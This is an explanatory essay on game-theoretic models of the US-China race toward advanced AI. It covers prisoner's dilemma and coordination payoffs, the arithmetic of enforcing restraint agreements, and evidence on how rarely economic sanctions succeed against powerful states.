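# The prisoner's dilemma in international AI governance: why defection is hard to punish among nuclear-armed states

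## The prisoner's dilemma between states that no one can compel

The prisoner's dilemma is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In it, two parties would both gain from cooperating, but each does better by not cooperating. In writing on AI governance, the parties are usually the United States and China. Both might be safer if both held back their most advanced AI systems. But each has reasons to keep building whatever the other does, and no higher authority can hold either to a promise. Both also have nuclear weapons, which limits what either can do if the other breaks a promise.

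The AI systems at issue range from the strongest current models to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that develops a decisive system before its rival may gain a great deal. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, count influence over standards, new markets and military advantage among these gains. They also list dangers to every country, such as AI that nobody controls, or AI that helps non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. An agreement to slow down would reduce these dangers, but each side would have to give up its chance to be first.

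### From two prisoners to two states

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Many accounts also credit Tucker with the name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces its earliest known use in print to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa.

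In the prisoner's dilemma, police hold two suspects in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, confessing brings freedom instead of a token sentence. If the other confesses, it brings early parole instead of the long sentence. So both confess, and both end up worse off than if they had both stayed silent.

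Abraham and colleagues replace the suspects with two countries. Each chooses between developing AI at a baseline pace and developing it faster with less attention to risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets up a similar choice between pausing and advancing. Here, a state either limits its advanced AI or races. Racing counts as defection whether the state openly refuses an agreement or signs one and secretly keeps racing.

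Four letters stand for what a state gets. T is its payoff when it alone races, R when both limit, P when both race, and S when it alone limits. Gan's illustrative values, with the American payoff first in each cell, give this table:

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 2.5, 2.5 (R, R) | 0.6, 3.2 (S, T) |
| United States races | 3.2, 0.6 (T, S) | 1.0, 1.0 (P, P) |

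The numbers come from a few assumptions. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of sole control over the most advanced AI at a further 4. Two states that make the same choice have equal shares of control, worth 2 to each. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out all of this value is 10 percent if both limit, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and limiting costs 0.2. The four payoffs follow:

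- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- P = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so readers can use the table to follow the logic but not to estimate how much is at stake.

If China limits, the United States gets 2.5 by limiting and 3.2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0.6 by limiting and 1.0 by racing. Racing yields more in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1.0, although both would have preferred the 2.5 from mutual restraint. Taking turns at racing alone would also leave them worse off than mutual restraint, since 3.2 and 0.6 average only 1.9.

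Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither state can gain by changing only its own strategy. If one state stopped racing while the other continued, its payoff would fall from 1.0 to 0.6. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because a state that broke away from it would raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2.

So a state has two separate reasons to race. It gains 0.7 by racing against a rival that holds back (temptation), and it loses 0.4 by holding back against a rival that races (fear). American officials and executives have expressed both. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads in AI "wins", which is the reasoning behind the temptation payoff, T. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a warning from Dario Amodei,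 the head of the AI company Anthropic, that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. This amounts to a description of S, the payoff for holding back while a rival races.

People can disagree about whether these payoffs are right. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, and if racing is dangerous enough, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each side wants to restrain itself as long as it expects the other to. This section assumes the order T > R > P > S, and the next takes up the dispute.

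### Why a contract does not settle it

People inside a country often escape prisoner's dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who each own a cap that the other would like better. Whatever the other does, each is better off keeping their own cap. Any sale of goods has this structure, but trade goes on, in large part because a buyer who takes the goods without paying can end up in court. In the table's terms, a judge who reliably took more than 0.7 from whoever broke the deal would bring the payoff from cheating (T) below the payoff from mutual cooperation (R). The judge can do this because police will collect the money if the loser refuses to pay.

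Game theorists call a game non-cooperative when the players have no way to make a binding agreement. The players can still talk and sign agreements, but no one can enforce what they sign. The United States and China are in this position because each can veto the decisions of the UN Security Council, the closest thing to an authority over states.

On November 20, 2026, after meeting Xi Jinping in China, Trump announced that the two had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had yet given details of their content, timing or application. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports a more specific commitment. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions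 that use AI, and that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both presidents may mean what they said, but their sincerity does not change the payoffs in the table.

### Which nuclear-armed states lead in AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts their total at about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with some 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use.

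Advanced AI comes from far fewer countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea, which has no nuclear weapons, produced five, while Britain and France produced one each. The other five nuclear-armed states do not appear in the report's chart of selected countries. The count relies on a hand-picked dataset and gives minor and major notable models equal weight, so it is a poor measure of who is ahead. An index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI is more useful for that. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag may reach nine months as export controls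 and other American measures take effect.

The two states whose restraint matters most are both nuclear powers, but one is ahead, so a table with identical payoffs for both is a simplification. The leader probably has more to lose from a pause that its rival breaks, and the follower may value a secret advance more because it starts from behind. The dilemma does not depend on equal payoffs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the argument compares each player's payoffs only with that player's own other payoffs, so American and Chinese numbers need not match or share a scale. The dilemma can hold even when only one side is tempted to break mutual restraint. Suppose that the United States preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, but knew that China did not. It would expect China to race and would race too, because mutual racing (P) is still better for it than holding back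 while China races (S).

### How much punishment is enough

No court can lower T, the payoff from defecting while the other side cooperates, so the other party to the agreement has to lower it by punishing the defector. The less likely the punishment is, the larger it must be to deter defection.

Take a state that is thinking about cheating while its rival complies. Let q be the chance that punishment follows, and L the loss that the punishment inflicts. If no punishment comes, the cheater gets T. If it does come, the cheater gets T − L. On average the cheater can expect

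(1 − q) × T + q × (T − L) = T − q × L.

Compliance brings R. The state therefore has no reason to cheat as long as R is at least as large as T − q × L, which rearranges to

q × L ≥ T − R.

Under this enforcement condition, the chance of punishment (q) times the size of the punishment must be at least the gain from cheating, which is 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 with the values above. Here q is the would-be cheater's own estimate, so even an inspection system that would catch every violation deters little if that government believes it can evade detection.

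The chance q has two parts. The rival must detect the cheating, and then it must actually punish. If the chance of detection is 70 percent, and the chance of punishment once the rival has detected the cheating is 50 percent, then q is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. The punishment has to inflict a loss of 2, because 0.35 × 2 = 0.7. Weaker resolve raises the requirement quickly:

| Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | q | Loss needed |
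|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |
| 70% | 50% | 35% | 2.0 |
| 70% | 25% | 17.5% | 4.0 |
| 70% | 10% | 7% | 10.0 |

A loss of 4.0 would reduce the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to −0.8. In Gan's formula, that is a racing state's payoff after an AI catastrophe, when it has nothing of value left and has still paid for development. So on these numbers, if the probability of punishment, q, is below 17.5 percent, a punishment deters only if it is worse for the cheater than the catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

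Much of that doubt concerns the punisher. A threat is credible if the state that made it would still want to carry it out once the moment came. By then the threat has failed in its purpose, since the cheating has happened, and carrying it out may be expensive. In the one-round game there is a simple test. A state that discovers cheating and goes on holding back gets S, or 0.6. It will punish only if punishing leaves it with more than 0.6 after all the costs, including whatever the cheater does in return. A government can announce a punishment that fails this test, but the rival can do the same sum and discount the announcement. (When states expect to deal with each other again, a reputation for following through may be worth some cost, a matter for the later section on resuming the race.)

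In Gan's own example, the threat to punish cheating is credible, because a state that discovers it gets 1.0 by racing again and only 0.6 by not doing so. Punishment lowers the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. Dividing the 0.7 gained from undetected cheating by this loss gives a required detection probability, q, of about 32 percent. Gan gets the same figure from the rate at which monitoring finds violations. This is surprisingly low, but it is only the level needed for deterrence. A state that cheated anyway would still get away with it about 68 percent of the time.

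Meeting the enforcement condition also does less than a court would. It removes the temptation to cheat on a rival that complies, but not the fear that the rival will race. A state that expects its rival to race still prefers racing (a payoff of 1.0) to restraint (0.6). In Gan's model, mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both equilibria even with adequate monitoring, and the two governments must still come to expect restraint from each other. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, gave the pessimistic view in the Associated Press report: "we don't have trust and we can't verify."

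A state with evidence that a rival has defected could punish it in four ways: economic sanctions, military force, sabotage of the rival's AI projects, or resuming the AI race. A later section covers detection.

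## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

In Gan's illustrative table, a state gets 3.2 by racing alone (T) and 2.5 from mutual restraint (R), so it is tempted to race. The table assumes a 20 percent chance of catastrophe when only one state races. If that chance were above 34 percent and the rest of the example stayed the same, racing alone would yield less than 2.5. Neither state would then gain by breaking an agreement that the other was keeping, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game.

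Which of these games the United States and China are in depends mainly on how the danger of racing compares with the prize for winning. In a coordination game, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without punishment. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so two states that each expect the other to race can still end up racing.

Formal work on this trade-off started with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each decides how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so competition pushes all of them to be less careful. According to Abraham and colleagues, the choice depends on the teams' research capability, their hostility to each other and what they know. Teams that know a lot about a rival's progress may skimp more on safety. The 2016 model does not allow a catastrophe to be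 worse than winning is good, and it leaves out why the players invest in a race at all. Later models address both limitations.

### When the shared risk outweighs the prize

Abraham and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The two countries choose once, at the same time, between the baseline pace and the faster, riskier one. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. (A repeated version of the model belongs with the later section on resuming the race.) Four quantities determine the payoffs:

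- A is what the first country to develop AGI gets.
- B is what the other country gets as the technology spreads to it.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.
- c is the cost that each country bears if either of them accelerates, from dangers such as uncontrolled AI.

Two countries on the same pace each have a 50 percent chance of coming first. In the letters used for Gan's table, the expected payoffs are:

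- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

A country gains by accelerating alone when T exceeds R, which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The reward for accelerating is the increase in a country's chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better coming first is than coming second. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this reward is larger than the harm that acceleration does to both countries, and a coordination game if the harm is larger.

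Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 percent, and the prize for coming first is 8 more than the prize for coming second, so the reward is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A shared cost of 1 is below that, and a shared cost of 3 is above it:

| Shared cost c | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
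| 3 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 | Coordination game |

A country gains 0.6 by breaking mutual restraint when c is 1, but loses 1.4 when c is 3. A smaller prize can have the same effect as a larger risk. If c stays at 1 but the country that comes second gets 6 instead of 2, accelerating is worth only 0.8, and a country no longer has an incentive to break mutual restraint.

Raising c does not remove the fear of being left behind. P is higher than S by 1.6 in both rows, and would be even if c were a thousand, because both countries bear the cost c once either accelerates. A country that holds back on its own therefore gives up some of its chance of coming first without making itself any safer.

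*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds a pessimistic theory on this cancellation. It assumes that the race is already under way and that the side that comes second gets almost nothing, whereas Abraham and colleagues look at the choice before a race begins. Both sides would suffer the same catastrophe, so its size doesn't affect either side's choice between deploying now and waiting. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of conditions in which states deploy AI despite a negative expected result, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The two models are compatible because a large shared risk makes restraint stable between countries that expect restraint but doesn't deter countries that already expect a race.

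### When a lone pause pays

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about a state holding back alone. In its model, two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to maximise safety. A state that pauses and then wins does so safely, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely.

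The other variables are the capability gap between the leader and the follower, the winner's advantage, the loss from uncontrolled superintelligence (C) and the uncertainty of the technology. The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. The value of a safe win is set at 1, so a C of 2 means losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with the uncertainty set at 0.2. If both race or both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one races, the model divides the safety it gives up by the uncertainty, 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75, and its chance of winning becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)), or about 68 percent. The state that pauses still wins 32 percent of the time. The payoffs are:

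- T = 0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C)
- R = 0.5
- P = 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C
- S = 0.32 − 0.68 × 0.15C

Before rounding, T falls below R when C reaches about 0.76, and S rises above P when C reaches about 2.16. These are the two thresholds for pausing. At the lower one, a state will pause if its rival does. At the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call the resulting situations "worlds":

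| Loss C | T | R | P | S | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.350 | 0.270 | Preemption: both race |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 0.219 | Trust: both pause or both race |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.500 | −0.025 | 0.015 | Safe Harmony: both pause |

Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the RAND model because the two models differ on what causes the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger arises if anyone accelerates, while in Roussel and colleagues' model it depends on who wins. When both states race, the chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent. When one pauses, that chance applies only if the racing state wins, which happens 68 percent of the time, so the overall chance falls to about 10 percent. A state that pauses alone therefore gives up some of its chance of winning in return for a lower risk of catastrophe, which is worthwhile if the loss from a catastrophe is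 large enough.

The same change to the RAND model produces the same result. Suppose the countries bear the cost c only when an accelerating country comes first, with A still at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.3. A country then no longer gains by accelerating alone if c exceeds about 2.3, and it does better to hold back against an accelerating rival if c exceeds about 5.3.

Which assumption is more accurate depends on what a pause involves. A state that keeps developing AI slowly and carefully might still build superintelligence first and make the outcome safer. A state that shuts down its leading projects cannot win the race, so its pause leaves the rival's 15 percent risk unchanged, and it never gains by holding back alone. Roussel and colleagues present their paper as a case for a moratorium, but their result fits careful development better. They also assume that the race stops once one side wins,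 though they acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. If it did, the winner's caution would protect everyone less.

A lone pause could also reduce the danger because two racing states may be riskier than one. In Gan's example, a second racing state doubles the chance of catastrophe to 40 percent. With the other values unchanged, that chance would have to exceed about 53 percent to make a lone pause worthwhile.

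The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state leads the other. Suppose the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both followed the same policy, and that C is 1. The follower can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent by racing while the leader pauses, and that gain makes racing worth the danger. The leader still does slightly better by pausing, because it keeps a 56 percent chance of winning and avoids most of the risk from its own haste. The follower is tempted to race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 1.57, roughly twice the threshold for equal states. So if the American lead is real, an agreement may need to do more to change China's incentives than America's.

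These thresholds change a lot with the other inputs. If the loser of the race keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the thresholds for equal states drop from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 0.23 and 1.22. If the uncertainty is 0.1 instead of 0.2, they rise to about 1.59 and 8.86, because racing then gives a much surer advantage. Roussel and colleagues say this uncertainty is about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins, so it works more like a measure of how much luck matters. Nobody can measure it well enough to say which side of a threshold the real race is on.

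Using a different method, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that more danger favours restraint. In their model, two companies can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the most advanced AI moves further ahead of what safety research can handle. They mainly study equilibria in which each company reacts only to the current state of the race. Among these, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are possible when it is intermediate, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

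The companies can respond to each other, so a pause by one company can work in another way. A company that stops can rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster, which gives the rival a reason to stop too once it is ahead. But in the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind always races to catch up, while the leader advances to a certain point and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. An American government that followed this strategy while in the lead would have to let China close the gap. Hidden progress makes this arrangement harder to sustain (see the later section on detection).

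### The case for calling it a trust dilemma

Some writers argue that the race is already a coordination game, often called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that however fast the competitors are going, it is not clear that going fast serves even their own interests.

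In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two beliefs held by those who want the United States to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their survival. They argue that these beliefs also imply that a race would be disastrous. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat any army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people who did control it could overpower the rest of their country, so an American victory might end American democracy.

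Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint (R), 2 for racing alone (T), 1 for mutual racing (P) and 0 for holding back alone (S). The large gap between 10 and 2 reflects how dangerous they think a race would be, but they note that their argument needs only a slight preference for mutual restraint over racing alone. The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be overwhelming. A government that expects AI to be powerful but controllable, and to give an advantage short of total dominance, can reject the argument and still want to race.

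Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, move from one game to the other in steps. They stress that only the order of the numbers matters:

| Step in the argument | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A race makes catastrophes more likely | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

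Their warning about catastrophes, which takes up much of the paper, does not change the game by itself. It lowers the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing alone still beats mutual restraint by 4 to 3. (A lone racer would run many of the same risks, so they could also have lowered T, the payoff for racing alone.) The temptation to race disappears only when they question the value of winning. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, spies can steal a model, and a state that is falling behind can sabotage the leader. An extremely fast burst of progress might produce a large lead, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its own AI.

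The final step raises R from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation, but those benefits depend partly on verification and enforcement. Their last row describes the game as it would be if cooperation worked, so it cannot show that two states could cooperate without enforcement.

A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, reduces the question to one comparison. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, it gains a certain amount and the other side loses the same amount. If it loses control, both suffer a catastrophe that is k times as bad as winning is good. Racing alone then pays less than mutual restraint once the chance of losing control exceeds

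1 / (1 + k).

If the catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, the chance of catastrophe has to exceed 50 percent. The threshold falls to 10 percent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds with this calculation to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

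Ash had another objection, which the formula does not resolve. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but those who fear AI most think building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If a rival builds one in secret, a state that held back has nothing to retaliate with. In the post's model, as in RAND's, being the only one to hold back is worse than joining the race unless catastrophe is certain. The post acknowledges that verification and assurance are the hard part.

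The formula also requires a worse catastrophe than the model by Roussel and colleagues does. At a 15 percent risk, the catastrophe must be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with only 0.76 times in their model. Most of the difference comes from what each side gets under mutual restraint. In the post, restraint is worth nothing because nobody ever builds superintelligence, whereas in the model, two states that pause still have an even chance of a safe win. This suggests that states would more easily keep an agreement to delay superintelligence until someone can build it safely than a permanent ban, provided that each expects a fair share of what comes later.

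### Governments act on the risk they perceive

Governments will act on their own estimates of risk, which may be low. In the RAND model, both countries share one assessment of the risks and benefits. If they believe the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks, they behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, even if they are wrong. Including risk also changes the outcome in Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root's first model is a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, but conditions for cooperation appear once the game includes accumulating existential risks.

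Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the government safety institutes that followed. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence about which game states are playing. That depends on the size of the feared loss relative to the prize, and the advances that make AI look more dangerous also make winning look more valuable. Much of the evidence also comes from scientists, the public and an American administration that has since left office.

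Even officials who take the danger seriously may accept it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". According to the paper, critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground.

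Katzke and Futerman show how such a choice can be rational. Suppose the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, since China would either dominate the United States or lose control itself. It will then build, because 10 percent is the smaller risk. On these numbers, it would change its mind only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

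Leaders may also have different stakes from their countries. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years, which can favour short-term gains over the national interest. A reader of the forum post suggested that a leader might also want superintelligence quickly because it could let them live far longer instead of dying of old age. The post itself relies on the stated views of AI executives such as Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. But executives do not sign treaties, and by the post's own formula, 10 percent is enough only for someone who thinks the catastrophe would be at least nine times as bad as winning would be good. The post also reports that Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, and that outsiders find it hard to know how much weight to give this.

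Two governments may disagree about the risk, and if one is tempted to race, that is enough to make both race, as the previous section explained. In the RAND example, suppose the United States puts the shared cost at 3 and China puts it at 1. The United States would keep an agreement if China did, but China would break it, because it prefers the payoff of 6.6 from breaking it to the 6.0 from keeping it. If the United States knows this, it will race too.

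Two governments that agree on the loss from racing may still race if they misjudge each other. If both privately put the loss at 3 but each thinks the other puts it at 1, both will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing can become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. A state that speeds up convinces its rival that restraint is hopeless, and the rival's reaction then seems to prove the first state right. They take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

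### Assurance and punishment

The RAND example can show how much trust a coordination game requires. Let h be the chance, in one government's eyes, that the other will hold back. If the other does hold back, restraint pays c − 1.6 more than racing. If it does not, restraint pays 1.6 less. Restraint is therefore the better choice when h × (c − 1.6) is at least (1 − h) × 1.6, which simplifies to

h ≥ 1.6 / c.

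If the shared cost is 3, a government has to be at least 53 percent confident in its rival, and if the cost is 10, at least 16 percent. If the cost is 1, the required confidence is 160 percent, so no amount of trust is enough.

In a coordination game, the task is to raise h. Inspections can do this by showing each side what the other is doing. A state can also raise h by promising to hold back as long as its rival does. Katzke and Futerman suggest that such a promise, if credible, would be enough to get the rival to hold back too. The promise is credible in a coordination game because the state making it would want to keep it, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma that state would do better by racing while its rival held back.

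A prisoner's dilemma needs punishment as well. With a shared cost of 1, accelerating alone brings 0.6 more than mutual restraint, so the chance of punishment times the loss it inflicts (q × L) must be at least 0.6. Punishment aimed at a lone violator also reduces the trust that restraint requires, because it adds to what a state loses by racing against a rival that complies:

h ≥ 1.6 / (c + q × L).

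If the expected punishment is 2 and the shared harm is 1, the required confidence is 53 percent, the same as with a shared harm of 3 and no punishment. So a believable threat can make up for a government's low estimate of the danger.

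## Why economic sanctions are weak against powerful states

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that one government (the sender) places on another (the target) to change its behaviour. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) counts about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 ten years earlier, and the United States accounts for almost half of all cases.

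A sanction works like a fine for cheating on an agreement. In Gan's example, the gain from cheating is 0.7, so a fine deters cheating only if its probability times its size is at least 0.7.

To deter cheating, sanctions also have to depend on what the target does. Suppose that American sanctions lowered China's payoff by 1.0 and that Washington would keep them in place whatever China did. China's payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 if it complied and from 3.2 to 2.2 if it cheated, so it would still gain 0.7 more by cheating. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) gives three conditions for sanctions to succeed: the sender must credibly promise to lift them, the sender must be able to hurt the target while bearing its own losses, and the target must lack other places to buy and sell.

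### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known attempt to measure the success of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007). They studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, and split some of them by target, aim or phase to get 204 observations. They gave each observation two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal can qualify.

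By this standard, sanctions succeeded 34 percent of the time, with large differences between goals:

| Sender's goal | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |

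Forcing a state to give up a leading AI project would probably belong in one of the last two rows of the table. A success rate of about 30 percent is too high an estimate for a dispute between the United States and China. When the sender and target were already antagonists, sanctions succeeded 19 percent of the time, or in nine cases. In seven of those nine, the sender also used or threatened military force. Autocracies gave way in 28 percent of observations, compared with 47 percent for democracies.

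The sender's economy was also about 105 times as large as the target's at the median. The American economy is less than twice the size of China's. Hufbauer and colleagues found that relative size made little difference to success, even when the sender's economy was no more than ten times as large. But two nuclear-armed states with economies of comparable size are so far from the typical case that the data provide little evidence about them.

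Others think that even 34 percent is far too high. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, went back over an earlier edition of the same dataset, which had 115 cases and claimed 40 successes. He accepted five:

| Pape's verdict on the 40 claimed successes | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct or indirect use of force settled the dispute | 18 |
| No evidence that the target made the demanded concession | 8 |
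| Not a case of economic sanctions | 6 |
| Outcome unclear | 3 |
| Success for sanctions | 5 |

That leaves a success rate of about 4 percent. Much of the gap arises because the two studies address different questions. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions for helping, even alongside military pressure, whereas Pape asks what sanctions can achieve alone. Pape's question is more relevant here, because if nuclear weapons make force too dangerous, sanctions have to work without it. The dispute continued in the same journal the following year, with *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* and a contribution from Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original team.

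Both counts leave out cases in which the threat of sanctions was enough. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) therefore covers 1,412 cases in which a state threatened sanctions, imposed them or did both. The target gave in at least partly in 27 percent of these cases. If negotiated settlements also count as successes, the success rate rises to 41 percent, or 576 cases, of which 262 ended at the threat stage.

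On the broader definition, 46 percent of the cases that never went beyond a threat succeeded, compared with 37 percent of those in which sanctions were imposed. We would expect this if sanctions work like fines. A government that expects a fine larger than its gain gives way early, so the governments that end up under sanctions are disproportionately those that have decided to bear them. But 48 percent of the cases were purely trade disputes, where the stakes are lower, and a negotiated settlement may mean that the sender backed down too. The success rate of threats is evidence that sanctions deter some behaviour, but it gives little reason to expect them to deter a great power from pursuing superintelligence.

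Researchers also disagree about what makes sanctions work, partly because their results change with the variables they include. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 proposed factors by running a regression for every possible combination, 262,143 in all, on 842 cases from 1971 to 2000. Only severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were reliably linked to success for both threatened and imposed sanctions, and these are hard to arrange against China.

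### What keeps the fine small

Sanctions hurt a state less if it can replace the lost trade. Suppose a state would gain 0.7 from cheating and lose 2.0 from a complete break in trade, and the chance of punishment is 50 percent. If it cannot replace any of the trade, its expected loss is 1.0, which is more than it gains. If it can replace 30 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.7, equal to the gain. If it can replace 60 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.4, and the state is better off cheating.

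Sanctions do the most harm to states with few alternatives. The Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions* (2025) names developing countries and economies that rely on a narrow range of exports as particularly vulnerable. China, by contrast, makes and sells almost everything. A large state also has officials who can ration scarce goods and find new suppliers, and Pape argues that most modern states can soften the damage this way. Where a state can't soften the damage, its rulers can often shift the burden onto opponents or people with no political voice. Pape adds that nationalism makes whole societies willing to suffer rather than submit to foreigners.

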